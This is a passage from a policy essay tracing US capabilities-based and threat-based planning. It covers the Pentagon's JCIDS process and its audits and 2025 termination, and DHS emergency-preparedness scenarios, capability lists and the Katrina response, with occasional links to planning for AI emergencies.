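Lamb and colleagues argued for keeping threats because, without one, a planner cannot tell how much capability is enough, a problem similar to the one with Powell's Base Force. They also found the enemy tactics named in the 2001 review, "surprise, deception, and asymmetric warfare", too vague to plan against. Planners who followed such a list came close to preparing for anything except what they thought most likely. Lamb and colleagues wrote that uncertainty, taken absolutely, is "the antithesis of planning", and that when planners give no clear reason to prefer one purchase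 over another, less rational influences are likely to determine the choice.

In their view, the real innovation was to examine a much wider variety of threats and ways to meet them. Davis had proposed something similar. The Pentagon already had many scenarios before 2000, but it usually did not analyze the unfamiliar ones. It lacked suitable models for wars without large battles, and leaders had little will to act on the results.

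### JCIDS: turning the idea into procedure

Rumsfeld also wanted to change the system because each armed service worked out what it needed from its own picture of war, and the Pentagon tried to fit the results together at the end. The services had often tested their plans against scenarios that left out one another's contributions. In July 2002, Rumsfeld called the annual result "a train wreck" and promised, "I'll be the meat grinder." *Capabilities-Based Planning* (Walker 2005), a student paper by an Army colonel at the Army War College, quotes these remarks and describes the system that followed.

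In March 2002, Rumsfeld asked for a study of other ways to evaluate military requirements. According to the Association of the United States Army's *A New Look at Requirements*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs approved the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) on June 24, 2003, to replace the existing process.

The chairman revised the instructions nine months later, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (2004). The process begins with national strategy and with written concepts of how US forces will operate in the future. Staff then carry out a chain of analyses:

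1. **Functional area analysis.** They list the tasks that forces must perform, the conditions they will face and the standard they must meet. One input is the range of capabilities that an adversary might use.
2. **Functional needs analysis.** They compare those tasks with what current and already planned forces can do. This produces a list of gaps, with dates by which each needs a solution, and may also reveal duplication.
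3. **Functional solution analysis.** They look for ways to fill the gaps. New equipment is only one possibility, along with changes to doctrine, organization, training, leadership, personnel and facilities.

In the invented example, one task might be to land an armored brigade at a damaged port within four days. The needs analysis would show that nobody can do it. The solution might be a new kind of ship, equipment stored nearby, or an agreement to use a neighbor's port. If the task could not be done without new equipment, the staff would write a document making the case for buying it. A council of senior officers reviewed the most important proposals.

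The new process was meant to reverse the order of the old one. Rumsfeld would give guidance at the start, the analysis would identify what the forces needed jointly, and the services would then have to fund it. Walker compared the old system to K-Mart, which tried to make each part of its business profitable, and the new one to Wal-Mart, which began with what customers wanted. The customers in his comparison were the commanders who would lead US forces in war. Under the new system, they advised Rumsfeld before he issued his guidance.

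The later steps in the planning process depended on the top-level concepts. By 2005 the Pentagon had drafts of four, covering homeland security, strategic deterrence, major combat and stability operations. Lamb and colleagues judged all four too broad to help anyone choose among capabilities. The deterrence concept was so broad that virtually every US military capability was relevant to it. A needs analysis based on such a concept can identify gaps almost anywhere, but it gives no reason to fill one before another.

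### The Analytic Agenda

Capabilities can be compared fairly only if everyone tests them under the same conditions. If the Navy assumes ten days' warning and the Army assumes four, their results will differ for reasons unrelated to their ships or tanks. The Analytic Agenda was the Pentagon's plan for a shared library of scenarios and data. Walker describes the aim as an "apples-to-apples" comparison, with common scenarios across the offices involved and perhaps common models and performance data. In 2005 he still listed it among the main challenges to making the new system work.

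The armed services employed most of the Pentagon's analysts, and each service used its own models and data. Lamb and colleagues wanted official planning cases to replace the ones analysts had been inventing for themselves. They also wanted official data, open to inspection, so that nobody could win an argument by relying on an assumption hidden in a database.

A shared library could, however, make planners even more reluctant to change a scenario's assumptions, because doing so makes a study harder to compare with others. The National Research Council committee proposed using the approved scenario as a common starting point and concentrating on varying it. Without that variation, the Pentagon would have more fixed scenarios than the original two, which is an improvement, but it would not be using Davis's method.

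### The official meaning of "capability"

The glossary of the March 2004 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction defines a capability as "the ability to execute a specified course of action". Its intended users were to define it in broad operational terms. This fits Davis's emphasis on missions over equipment, but "a specified course of action" sounds much narrower than the general means he had in mind.

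Officials did not use the word "capability" consistently. The same glossary defines "capability gaps" as missing resources rather than missing abilities. In the 2001 review, "capabilities" could also mean whatever an enemy might use against the United States.

The new vocabulary also did not change old preferences. In an example from Lamb and colleagues, someone who believes the best weapon against a tank is another tank can stop naming a particular enemy, ask for an antitank "capability", and still recommend a bigger, heavier tank.

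## 2007 to 2026: Failures of capabilities-based planning and the return to named threats

By 2007, the Pentagon had offices, procedures and databases for capabilities-based planning, but its officials still disagreed about what the term meant. Michael Fitzsimmons, a defense analyst, wrote that year that the building probably had as many definitions of it as phone numbers. He was a sympathetic critic who thought the phrase stood for a few simple, sensible ideas: planners should prepare for more kinds of mission, plan for the military as a whole instead of for each service separately, compare choices by how much they reduce the risk to the country, and consider training and organization as well as equipment.

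Fitzsimmons asked whose capabilities the planning was based on, since officials had used the word for both the enemy's and America's in the 2001 review. Starting from the enemy's capabilities produces a list of threats without country names, while starting from America's produces a list of tasks. Officers also used "capability" for an objective such as taking a hill, for the maneuver that takes it, and for the infantry company that carries out the maneuver. In the summer of 2004, the Pentagon tried to write one universal definition that covered effects, standards, conditions, means, ways and tasks. Fitzsimmons thought the result defeated the purpose of defining the term.

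Like Lamb and colleagues, he thought planners still needed threats to plan against. He argued that if the world has become less predictable, planners need more scenarios and more varied ones, but each must still be specific.

### Four obstacles

Fitzsimmons saw four serious obstacles, and the one that had troubled analysts longest was that many military assets serve several missions. A Predator drone can watch a road or fire a missile, so it is unclear how much of its cost belongs to surveillance and how much to strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone fleet costs $100 million and a rival aircraft that can only strike costs $60 million. Which is the cheaper way to strike depends on how the planner divides the drone fleet's cost, an accounting choice that has nothing to do with either aircraft. The drone fleet is cheaper if the planner charges half of its cost to strike, or $50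 million, but more expensive if the planner charges 70 percent, or $70 million.

A planner can avoid this by comparing whole packages of equipment instead of single items, but 20 candidate items can make more than a million packages. The next obstacle Fitzsimmons identified was the amount of analysis required, which had already worried Davis. Most of the money and staff for defense analysis had gone into models of large battles between armies, which were becoming less relevant.

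Planners of future forces and planners of current operations also had different needs. A regional commander has to be ready to carry out a particular war plan this year with existing equipment, so advice to consider a broad range of missions and alternatives is of limited use.

Fitzsimmons thought the armed services' incentives were perhaps the greatest difficulty. The services wrote the budgets. Officers on the Joint Staff were supposed to take a wider view, but their promotions depended on their own services. Only the defense secretary could overrule a service on its budget, and no secretary had the time or political capital to do it often. Each service's share of the budget had stayed remarkably stable for decades, even as the dangers changed greatly. Fitzsimmons acknowledged good reasons to leave the services in charge, including their expertise and the ideas that come from competition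 among them.

### What the auditors found

*Defense Acquisitions* (2008), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined how much had changed under JCIDS, the procedure that the Pentagon had created in 2003 to work out what its forces needed. It reviewed 203 of the most important proposals made since then. A council of senior officers had approved 140, another 57 were still under review, and six were inactive because their sponsors had not resubmitted them. The council had therefore approved 96 percent of the 146 proposals no longer under review.

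That rate is more worrying because the council did not rank what it approved. Reviewers did send weak proposals back for more work, and sponsors usually fixed them. But officials told GAO that they made trade-offs only within a proposal and did not set priorities across areas of military capability. In one case, special operations commanders wanted V-22 aircraft to be able to land on a planned Navy transport ship. The council agreed the need was valid, but meeting it would have required a major redesign and delayed the ship by several years, so the council approved the ship without that ability and asked for a study.

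The services sponsored 60 of the 90 initial proposals GAO examined, while the commanders responsible for military operations sponsored 12. The boards meant to manage the process for the whole military mostly had 12 or fewer staff members, while the Army and Air Force had several hundred people working on capabilities planning. A single supporting assessment could cost several million dollars, so the boards mostly reviewed documents that others had written.

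Reviewers sometimes found a joint solution, as when they noticed that an aircraft landing system the Navy proposed would also meet an Air Force need. They had less success with drones. The Air Force already had the Predator when the Army ordered a similar aircraft, the Warrior, from the same contractor under a separate contract.

Approval took an average of 319 days for a document describing a capability gap and 242 days for one proposing a system to fill it. Sponsors could spend a year or more preparing a proposal before submitting it. To get better satellite communications to its units in Iraq and Afghanistan sooner, the Army bought a $2 billion system outside the normal process, and so also avoided much of the usual oversight.

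According to GAO, the remaining cost of the Pentagon's major weapons programs rose from about four times annual funding in fiscal year 2000 to almost six times in 2007. Most of that increase came before the Pentagon began using JCIDS. The ratio jumped from 3.3 in 2002 to 5.2 in 2003, and was 5.3 in 2004 and 5.8 in 2007. The officers who ran JCIDS inherited more programs than the country could afford and failed to reduce the number.

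Pentagon officials generally agreed with GAO's recommendations but thought their existing methods and resources were enough to set priorities. A month later, *Capability Requirements Identification Development Process* (2008), an advisory review by the Pentagon's own Defense Business Board, called the process "neither effective nor adequate" for dealing with joint challenges in time.

GAO's *DOD Weapon Systems* (2011), which reviewed documents from fiscal year 2010, found that the council still did not prioritize requirements or consider redundancy across proposed programs. Army, Navy and Air Force officials said a clearer statement of priorities would be useful.

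Congress then narrowed the council's job, and from late 2018 each service approved the requirements that concerned it alone. The Joint Staff's guidance allowed 103 days for a review, but no evidence supported that figure. GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2021) tracked 12 documents from before and after the change, and none completed review within 103 days. The sample was too small to represent the whole system, but the Joint Staff had no reliable data on how long reviews took or how many programs had completed the revised process.

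### Failures of the idea and of the bureaucracy

Slow reviews, a bad database and understaffed boards would have hampered any planning method. Duplication also predated JCIDS. GAO noted that the services had historically developed weapons to counter specific threats, and that under the earlier system they often produced duplicates or equipment that did not work together.

The failure to set priorities has more to do with the idea of capabilities-based planning itself. As Lamb and colleagues had warned, a planner with no threat to measure against cannot tell how much capability is enough. Someone can always suggest a harder task or worse conditions. A threat-based planner has a stopping point, at least on paper, because there is no shortfall once the force can beat the named enemy.

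Davis wanted planners to choose within a budget, but the officers running JCIDS approved needs while other officials decided about money. A 2025 opinion article in Breaking Defense, written by someone who had coauthored a report on JCIDS, called this separation the system's most damning fault. Even a budget only limits total spending, and planners must still decide how to divide the money between defending US cities and preparing for a war in Asia. Fitzsimmons hoped that they could compare such different missions by how much risk to the country remained in each, but he admitted that the Pentagon's methods for doing so were immature. A government that lists the response capabilities it needs for AI emergencies will face the same problem, because it will probably find gaps everywhere and need a way to decide which to fill first.

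Defenders of capabilities-based planning can reply that the Pentagon never practiced much of it. Davis (2016), in *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*, examined the program of shared scenarios and studies that had succeeded the Analytic Agenda. Planners began with a rich set of challenges but narrowed them to a few specific cases, each dependent on many assumptions. They also accepted the services' existing programs uncritically. In 2011 the Pentagon's central analysis office disbanded its team for modeling whole military campaigns, which hampered the 2014 defense review. Davis wanted simpler models, more human war games and less work on detailed baseline cases, rather than simply a return to the old modeling.

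Davis was defending an approach he had helped to invent, and the officials he interviewed were divided; some saw great value in the existing work. Still, he agrees with the auditors about the power of the services. That does not fully clear the approach of blame. It had official backing, many analysts and about 15 years, yet the Pentagon still fell back on a few detailed cases. Two of the obstacles Fitzsimmons describes, shared assets and the volume of analysis, come from the method itself and would remain in a better-run organization.

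### Gates and the wars of 2009

While the auditors were studying procedure, US troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Robert Gates, who had succeeded Donald Rumsfeld as defense secretary, wanted to plan mainly for what he called "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries, with real limitations." The Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009) says this more or less explicitly abandoned Rumsfeld's policy. The Pentagon relied heavily on scenarios about specific countries in its next defense review. Gates planned to add about 20,000 soldiers to the Army, and the Air Force was moving toward drones and propeller aircraft suited to smaller wars.

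Critics of Rumsfeld's approach said it shortchanged ground troops in favor of advanced equipment for future wars, such as the F-22 fighter. Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired Army officer, asked whether the owner of a burning house on a hilltop should put out the fire or buy flood insurance. General James Mattis thought the Pentagon might also have lost public support when it stopped basing its plans on threats.

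Peters had a good point about urgency, but urgency is separate from the choice of planning method. Extra soldiers are useful in many kinds of war, so a capabilities-based planner could have asked for them too, and a threat-based planner worried about a future Chinese air force could have asked for the F-22. Much of the argument in 2009 was about how to divide money between current wars and possible later ones.

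Air & Space Forces Magazine argued for a mixture of the two approaches. It noted that nobody mentioned Iraq at Dick Cheney's confirmation hearing as defense secretary in March 1989, although the United States was at war with Iraq less than two years later. The United States won with weapons such as the F-117 stealth fighter, from programs that Harold Brown had started as defense secretary in the late 1970s. This shows that weapons can remain useful after the forecasts behind them are out of date, but it is poor evidence for planning without a named enemy, because the military of the late 1970s was preparing mainly for the Soviet Union. The magazine's publisher is an association that supports the Air Force, which stood to lose fighters under Gates's plan.

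### The case for naming an enemy

The harshest criticism came from Colonel Michael Pietrucha in USNI News in 2015. He thought planners had become "focused on a fog bank", preparing for an enemy with advanced weapons but no geography, allies, aims or preferred way of fighting. He contrasted this with AirLand Battle, the doctrine the Army presented in 1981 for fighting the Soviet Union in Central Europe. The Army knew the enemy's equipment and the terrain, and the doctrine guided its purchases and training.

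Pietrucha's main example was a short-range stealth fighter. In Europe in 1990, it would have had plenty of well-protected airfields. In a war with China, he wrote, Okinawa would be the only viable base for short-range fighters, and Chinese missiles could destroy it. Range and payload would then matter much more than stealth, and a bomber would be more useful. A planner who compares aircraft against a generic enemy may miss this.

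The example is a good argument against planning without a setting, which Pietrucha believed the Pentagon had adopted. Davis's method would have caught the problem if the planner had included a Pacific war and varied the number of usable bases. Pietrucha is less persuasive on deterrence. He listed many governments and armed groups that capabilities-based planning had failed to deter, from the Taliban to Russia, but he could not show that a different planning method would have stopped them. AirLand Battle is also an awkward model for his case, because it was designed for a war with the Soviet Union and the force built on it fought Iraq instead.

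Pietrucha quoted Sharon Burke, a former assistant defense secretary, who joked that capabilities-based planning meant the Pentagon no longer knew its enemy but "wanted really big weapons programs, anyway". Because the method had no stopping rule, an official with a favorite program could present almost any advanced weapon as filling a gap.

### China and Russia

The Pentagon's 2018 strategy, issued when Mattis was defense secretary, was built around competition with China and Russia. According to *The Next National Defense Strategy* (Hoffman, 2025), the size and shape of the force were set so that it could deter aggression in three regions in peacetime and, in a full-scale war, defeat one great power while deterring another enemy from taking advantage elsewhere. The 2022 strategy kept a version of this standard and made China the "pacing threat", the competitor against which the Pentagon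 measures its own progress.

Naming specific enemies did not settle how many of them the United States should be ready to fight at once. Mattis's planners had limited money and spent more of it on modernization than on a larger force, knowingly accepting greater risk if a second war broke out between 2018 and 2022. Critics argued that a force sized for one war would leave allies exposed. Hoffman, a former Pentagon force planner, replied that the Soviet Union had not attacked in Europe while the United States was fighting in Korea and Vietnam. He also thought that a two-war standard would draw money away from research and new equipment.

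The return to named threats did make some shortages easier to see. Hoffman reports that in war games about the Taiwan Strait, the United States was likely to run out of critical precision munitions in less than a week. An analyst needs assumptions about targets, distances and the enemy's defenses to produce such a figure, and planning against a generic enemy does not provide them. But in 2025 Hoffman judged that US forces had not modernized with the urgency or on the scale that the 2018 strategy had called for.

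A commission that Congress set up to review the 2018 strategy warned in November 2018 that the United States could suffer "a decisive military defeat" in a war over Taiwan or the Baltic. One member, Andrew Krepinevich, added a dissent complaining that his colleagues had themselves reverted to capabilities-based planning, according to The National Interest's *Why U.S. Military Strategy Should Return to the Basics*. He wrote that planners could now identify the major threats "with far greater clarity" than in the years after the Cold War and should use that knowledge.

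Krepinevich's argument is more modest than Pietrucha's because it depends on how much planners know. It allows capabilities-based planning in a period like the 1990s, when nobody could say who the next serious enemy would be. The National Interest article added that different enemies may call for different forces. Aircraft carriers might suit a war in the North Atlantic, while small warships, submarines and land-based missiles might be better for confining China's navy to nearby seas.

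### Two replies

Kathleen Hicks had already called the dispute largely false in her 2017 essay for CSIS. She pointed out that nobody still wanted to plan for only two threats, the original meaning of threat-based planning. In her view, people who missed it mostly liked having the word "threat" in the name. She thought the useful question was how to divide money between gaps planners can already see and needs that only a wider set of scenarios would reveal. Detailed scenarios are more useful when planners are more certain about them. But even a planner who is fairly sure of the enemy may be wrong about its tactics, so Hicks wanted to test forces against other plausible threats too.

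She wrote that the older label, capabilities-based planning, "cannot be resurrected" because officials had described the approach so badly in 2001.

Hicks was right that critics such as Pietrucha were attacking a version of capabilities-based planning without threats, which Davis had never proposed. She was less successful in answering their demand for a benchmark. A wider set of scenarios shows more places where the force might fail, but officials still have to decide which of those failures the country can accept.

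Hoffman tried to supply that ranking. He proposed that the next defense strategy, due in 2026, should replace the count of wars with six missions in order of priority:

1. Defend the US homeland.
2. Deter aggression in Asia, with allies.
3. Provide a modernized nuclear deterrent.
4. Conduct unconventional warfare, including counterterrorism.
5. Deter aggression in Europe, with allies.
6. Improve security in space.

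He argued that counting overseas wars leaves out some of these jobs, such as protecting US ports and power grids. It also focuses on what happens after deterrence has failed twice, although the strategy is meant to keep it from failing at all. A list of missions would show Congress what each part of the budget was for.

Hoffman kept specific enemies in the analysis. He wanted a long war in the Indo-Pacific as one scenario and a NATO war against Russia as another, partly as a hedge. A force designed only for Taiwan would consist largely of ships, aircraft and missiles, and might be poorly suited to a crisis on land. But some of his missions, such as "enhance space security", give planners little way to measure success, unlike Davis's illustrative goal of stopping an invading army within 100 kilometers. Hoffman ranked his missions by priority, but the ranking does not show how much of one is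 enough before money goes to the next.

### The end of JCIDS

On August 20, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to close down JCIDS. They gave three aims, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025): to identify the military's joint needs faster, to involve industry earlier, and to connect decisions about needs with decisions about money. The details are in the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a copy of the order from that November, after the department had begun calling itself the Department of War. The order made four main changes:

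- **Approval.** Each service decides on its own requirements, and the council stops approving them as far as the law allows. The Joint Staff has 15 days to rule on the few documents it still handles.
- **Ranking.** Every year, the council ranks the military's "Key Operational Problems", which it derives from the defense strategy and from plans for how the services will fight together.
- **Money.** A new board, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, takes problems from the top of that list and recommends funding from a central reserve, starting with the fiscal 2027 budget.
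- **Experiments.** A new engineering office works with companies and the services to test possible solutions.

The ranked list and the reserve address the lack of priorities and the separation of needs from budgets, the two faults most closely tied to the idea of capabilities-based planning. They also bring the Pentagon closer to Davis's method. The council can rank problems that involve a named enemy as well as problems that could arise in several wars, so the new system does not commit the Pentagon to either threat-based or capabilities-based planning.

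Hegseth and Feinberg reversed Rumsfeld's policy on the power of the services. The new order gives the services back control of their requirements after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. This should shorten the reviews, but it removes one of the few places where an outsider might notice that two services are buying the same drone.

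In January 2026, the Pentagon formally put a detailed replacement in place (Bertuca, 2026, *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*). It is too early to know whether the ranking will change what the services buy. In *Accelerating the Fielding of Capabilities for Combatant Commands*, a paper from the research organization MITRE, Tran (2026) finds that regional commanders still depend on processes run by others, even for the joint problems at the center of the new system. Solutions are therefore often designed around one service, with little early thought about how they will work with the others. Tran proposes putting a regional commander in charge of each funded problem, with the power to change the priorities and direct money toward making the services' equipment work together.

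## 2003 to 2026: Emergency planners turn scenarios into capability lists

In December 2003, six months after the Pentagon adopted JCIDS, President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set a national preparedness goal for terrorist attacks, natural disasters and other emergencies. The department copied the Pentagon's capabilities-based method, which Mengesha and colleagues have since adapted for AI. Of the American precedents, emergency planning is the closest to an AI crisis, because mayors, sheriffs, hospitals, governors, power companies and federal agencies each control part of the response, with no single commander. They also have to deal with events as different as an earthquake and a cyberattack.

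### Scenarios, tasks and capabilities

The department began with 15 scenarios. Twelve are attacks: a small nuclear bomb, anthrax, plague, four kinds of chemical attack, a radioactive "dirty bomb", ordinary explosives, contaminated food, foot-and-mouth disease and a cyberattack. The other three are an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane. The introduction to *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) borrows Davis's definition of capabilities-based planning almost word for word, including the economic framework.

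The officials wanted the smallest set of scenarios that would reveal the full range of jobs responders might have to do. They knowingly left out industrial accidents, transport accidents and common natural disasters. They also left out nuclear power plants, partly because regulators already required detailed emergency plans for each one. Neither intelligence agencies nor the police knew of a specific plot like any of the 12 attacks. The scenarios were test cases, much like the two wars Aspin had described as yardsticks.

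Working through the nuclear scenario in detail produced a useful finding. In the scenario, terrorists drive a 10-kiloton bomb into the business district of a large city and detonate it, causing hundreds of thousands of casualties. The planners concluded that rescuing people near the blast would probably save fewer lives than quickly telling people in the path of the fallout whether to leave or stay indoors. But their casualty estimate assumed that people exposed to the fallout neither left nor took shelter for 96 hours, because the software could not track their movements. A decision about how many hospital beds to prepare would therefore rest partly on a software limitation if it used that estimate.

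According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007), analysts used the scenarios to compile a catalog of nearly 4,800 tasks that might be needed to prevent, protect against, respond to or recover from a major event. The catalog did not specify who would do each one. Working groups from all levels of government, private companies and nonprofits then defined 37 capabilities, such as communications, evacuation, search and rescue, and disposal of explosive devices. An earlier version of the list had 36, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Preparedness System*.

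For each capability, the groups chose critical tasks from the catalog and ways to measure performance, and estimated the people and equipment needed. They assumed that local governments could already handle house fires, ordinary policing and seasonal floods.

### From anthrax to a performance target

Mass prophylaxis, which means giving people drugs or vaccines before they fall ill, shows how the chain worked. The working group estimated how much of this capability was needed using the anthrax scenario, in which terrorists release spores in a city from a concealed sprayer. A summary table in Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016) projects 13,000 deaths and injuries from such an attack.

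The group assumed that 2 million people in one metropolitan area might have inhaled spores and would need antibiotics. It took tasks from the catalog, such as opening dispensing sites, sending people with symptoms to hospital, checking medical histories, handing out the right dose and watching for bad reactions. It then set a target of getting the first drugs to everyone at risk within 48 hours of the state or local decision to provide them.

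To meet the target, the group called for 47 dispensing sites that could together serve 47,667 people an hour. Serving 2 million people at that rate would take 42 hours, which leaves six hours to get started. Staff had to reach their sites within three hours of notification, and equipment had to arrive within four. The group also generalized this to a ratio of one site for every 42,554 people, so a county of 425,000 would need ten.

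This level of detail gives local officials the stopping point that JCIDS lacked, but it depends on very favorable assumptions. Each site has to serve about 1,000 people an hour, day and night, with visitors arriving steadily and no shortage of staff. If the sites work at 80 percent of the planned rate, they need more than 52 hours and miss the deadline.

The drugs could also be late. The group assumed that federal supplies would arrive within 12 hours of the decision to send them, and a separate target allowed another 12 hours to move medical supplies from a warehouse to the dispensing sites. If federal and local officials made their decisions at the same moment and each delivery took all the time allowed, the federal supplies would reach the sites after 24 hours. Unless local stocks lasted through the first day, the sites would then have only 24 hours to serve 2 million people, or about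 83,000 an hour. The department expected local stocks to be insufficient. The city could therefore miss its deadline for serving everyone even if every agency met its own delivery target.

The department acknowledged that this analysis reflected only one of the 15 scenarios, so the numbers came from a point scenario despite the capability's general name.

The target for hospital capacity had a different problem. A state could meet it in full and still be far from ready for the scenario behind it. For an influenza pandemic, the department expected 733,000 patients in hospital on a given day. Its target was 500 extra beds per million people for infectious disease, or about 150,000 beds for a population of 300 million. Those beds would hold roughly a fifth of the patients, and existing beds would take some of the others.

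The department had told the working groups not to let their knowledge of existing resources limit their thinking. This helped them see the full need, but it postponed choosing within a budget, which Davis considered part of the method. The department called the resulting targets "ideal states" and left state and city governments to weigh them against risk and cost.

### The effect of a list dominated by terrorism

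The department chose so many attacks because the United States had less experience with terrorism than with natural disasters. This is sensible, since a fire chief in Florida can imagine a hurricane without a federal scenario but may never have thought about a nerve agent.

The terrorism scenarios had less effect on the list of 37 capabilities than one might expect from their number. A few capabilities, such as counterterrorism investigation and the detection of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, would be of little use in an earthquake. Most of the others, including communications, sheltering and emergency medical care, are useful in almost any disaster. The scenarios had more influence on the size of some capabilities and on which ones got priority. The eight national priorities the department named in 2007 included dealing with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive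 threats, as well as hospital capacity and mass prophylaxis. None of the eight mentioned evacuation or shelter, although Hurricane Katrina had struck two years earlier.

Sharon Caudle, who worked at GAO, had raised the issue in *Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning* (2005) while the system was still in draft. Caudle reported that many state and local officials thought the scenarios focused too much on terrorism. This mattered to them because federal preparedness money depended on state plans that followed the national goal. Caudle wrote that many people would instead prefer to build capabilities for the more likely disasters, at a scale local governments could afford and would use, and expand them with regional or federal help for a rare catastrophe.

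That works for shelters and ambulances, but less well when a rare event requires something that common ones don't, such as radiation detectors or anthrax antibiotics. The department's list had a purpose in those cases, and the best argument for a terrorism scenario is that it identifies the few things a city would otherwise never buy.

Planners had already had trouble choosing scenarios in 2002, when the Pentagon ran a series of tabletop exercises to clarify its role in domestic attacks. Goss (2005), in *Building a Contingency Menu*, recalls that the participants could not agree on which attacks were likely. They settled on nine very broad scenarios, such as "attack on a port", added many variations, and then spent so much time arguing about the scenarios that they made little progress on the plans. Goss had seen scenarios work better at the Salt Lake City Olympics, where planners had a limited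 number of events to prepare for.

Goss proposed that planners ask what any attacker could do, such as strike ships with a swarm of small boats, instead of which group would attack or where. This is close to the reasoning in the Pentagon's 2001 review. It leads planners to consider more kinds of attack, but it still starts from an enemy, so it helps little with a storm or an accident.

### What Caudle wanted from the Pentagon

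Caudle was more concerned that the department had copied the Pentagon's lists without the organization needed to use them. Defense planners had a clear customer, the commander who would have to carry out a mission, while the department served a "homeland security community" that ranged from federal agencies to individual citizens. Caudle feared that without someone responsible for the overall result, officials would just check off items on the task list. State and local officials had already said at an October 2004 workshop that they might become individually accountable for every task on it.

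The department had also paid consultants to draft long documents and then asked state and local officials for comments. Caudle thought these officials should have helped design the system, since they controlled most of the people and equipment. In rural areas, the local emergency manager was often a volunteer or had several other jobs, and help from a neighboring county could take many hours to arrive.

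Caudle's most useful example came from Canada, whose defense department gave each military capability a target of high, medium or low. A high target meant Canada had to be able to act effectively alone. A medium target could reflect a deliberate decision to accept some risk, and a low one meant Canadian units could join an operation but did not have to lead it. A county could use the same scale to decide that it needs its own search teams but can wait for the state's decontamination unit. Caudle expected politics to make such choices difficult, because local leaders might want a full set of capabilities.

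She was too optimistic about the American version. She described JCIDS largely as its designers intended, with boards that ranked proposals by priority, and suggested that the department create a similar board. Three years later, her agency found that the Pentagon was not setting priorities among proposals.

### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005. A major hurricane was already one of the 15 scenarios, and officials in Louisiana had rehearsed a much more specific one. In July 2004, FEMA and the state held a five-day exercise called Hurricane Pam in Baton Rouge. The imaginary storm had winds of 120 miles an hour, dropped up to 20 inches of rain and pushed water over the levees into New Orleans. It forced more than a million people to evacuate and destroyed at least 500,000 buildings. Participants drafted plans for search and rescue, shelters, medical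 care and debris removal.

Pam was about as accurate a forecast as planners can hope for. Thirteen months before Katrina, it had the right city, the right kind of disaster and roughly the right strength of storm. A House committee concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that officials had not finished putting Pam's lessons into practice. It found that the general evacuation by car went relatively well. But the mayor did not order a mandatory evacuation of New Orleans until 19 hours before landfall, and many people without cars were still in the city when it flooded.

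The House committee and the White House, the latter in its report *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), identified many of the same missing functions. The storm destroyed communications and officials had not arranged adequate alternatives, so commanders did not know what was happening or what other agencies were doing. FEMA could not move enough food, water and other supplies to the right places or keep track of them. Search and rescue, medical care, policing and emergency housing were poorly coordinated. The White House made 125 recommendations.

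Thompson, an Air Force colonel at the National Defense University, rated the military's help well once local responders were overwhelmed. The medical response worried him more, because it was disorganized even though the hurricane had directly caused relatively few serious injuries. An attack that suddenly injured thousands of people, or hit several cities at once, would expose the same weaknesses with far worse results.

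The response to Katrina failed even though the threat was already on planners' lists. In the invented example of the ministry, a specific plan was 90 percent effective against an event on its list. Pam shows that this figure assumes somebody has already hired the buses, bought the radios and settled who is in charge. Most of what failed in New Orleans would also have been needed after an earthquake or a bombing, which is a strong argument for funding such functions first. But general capacity would not have been enough, because someone had to think about a flood in New Orleans in particular to decide how many buses the city needed and how early they had to leave.

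### Local threats, common capabilities

In 2011, President Barack Obama replaced Bush's preparedness directive, and FEMA replaced the 37 target capabilities with 31 "core capabilities". The list later grew to 32. The core capabilities cover prevention, protection, response and recovery, as before, plus mitigation, which means acting before a disaster to reduce the damage.

The more important change was in how communities set their targets. Under the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, which FEMA introduced in 2012, each community lists the threats and hazards that concern it most, estimates their local effects, and sets a target for each core capability. The list of capabilities is the same nationwide, but how much of each capability a community aims for depends on the threats it faces.

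Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county is planning for a river flood and a leak from a chemical plant. The flood would force 8,000 people from their homes for two weeks, with two days' warning. The leak would force out 3,000 people for one night, with an hour's warning. The flood sets the target for shelter, at 8,000 beds. The leak sets the target for public alerts, because a warning system that takes six hours would be fast enough for the flood but too slow for the leak. If the county can shelter only 5,000 people, it would report a gap of 3,000 beds.

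This is a better mixture than the 2007 list. It addresses the complaint Goss heard from city planners, "one size does not fit all", and it lets planners use different threats to test different functions. Planners can still miss a threat, but the county will at least have shelters and alerts when it happens.

### Whether anyone could measure preparedness

After Katrina, Congress required FEMA to build a system for assessing how prepared the country was. GAO reported in October 2010 that FEMA had made only limited progress. In 2013, GAO told Congress that FEMA still lacked clear, objective and quantifiable capability requirements and the performance measures it needed to identify gaps across the country.

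Local targets made this harder in one respect. A state that reaches 90 percent of its target of sheltering 10,000 people would look better prepared than a similar state that reaches 40 percent of a target of 50,000, but the first can shelter 9,000 people and the second 20,000. States also rated themselves, and had reasons both to look competent and to show that they needed more money. FEMA later standardized the wording of targets, and communities filled in their own numbers of people and hours. This made their answers easier to add up and compare, but no easier to verify.

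Identifying a gap did not automatically lead to a decision about it. In May 2020, GAO was still recommending that FEMA work out what it would take to close the gaps in national capabilities and tell Congress what resources were needed. Any government that lists its AI response capabilities will need a test that an outsider can run, such as calling the duty officer at 3 a.m.

### "All-hazards" and "risk-informed"

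These lists are based on what emergency managers call "all-hazards" planning, which starts with common functions and adds annexes for particular hazards. In *Executive Order 14239*, signed on March 18, 2025, President Donald Trump told officials to review critical infrastructure policy and "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach". He also told them to review the 2011 preparedness directive.

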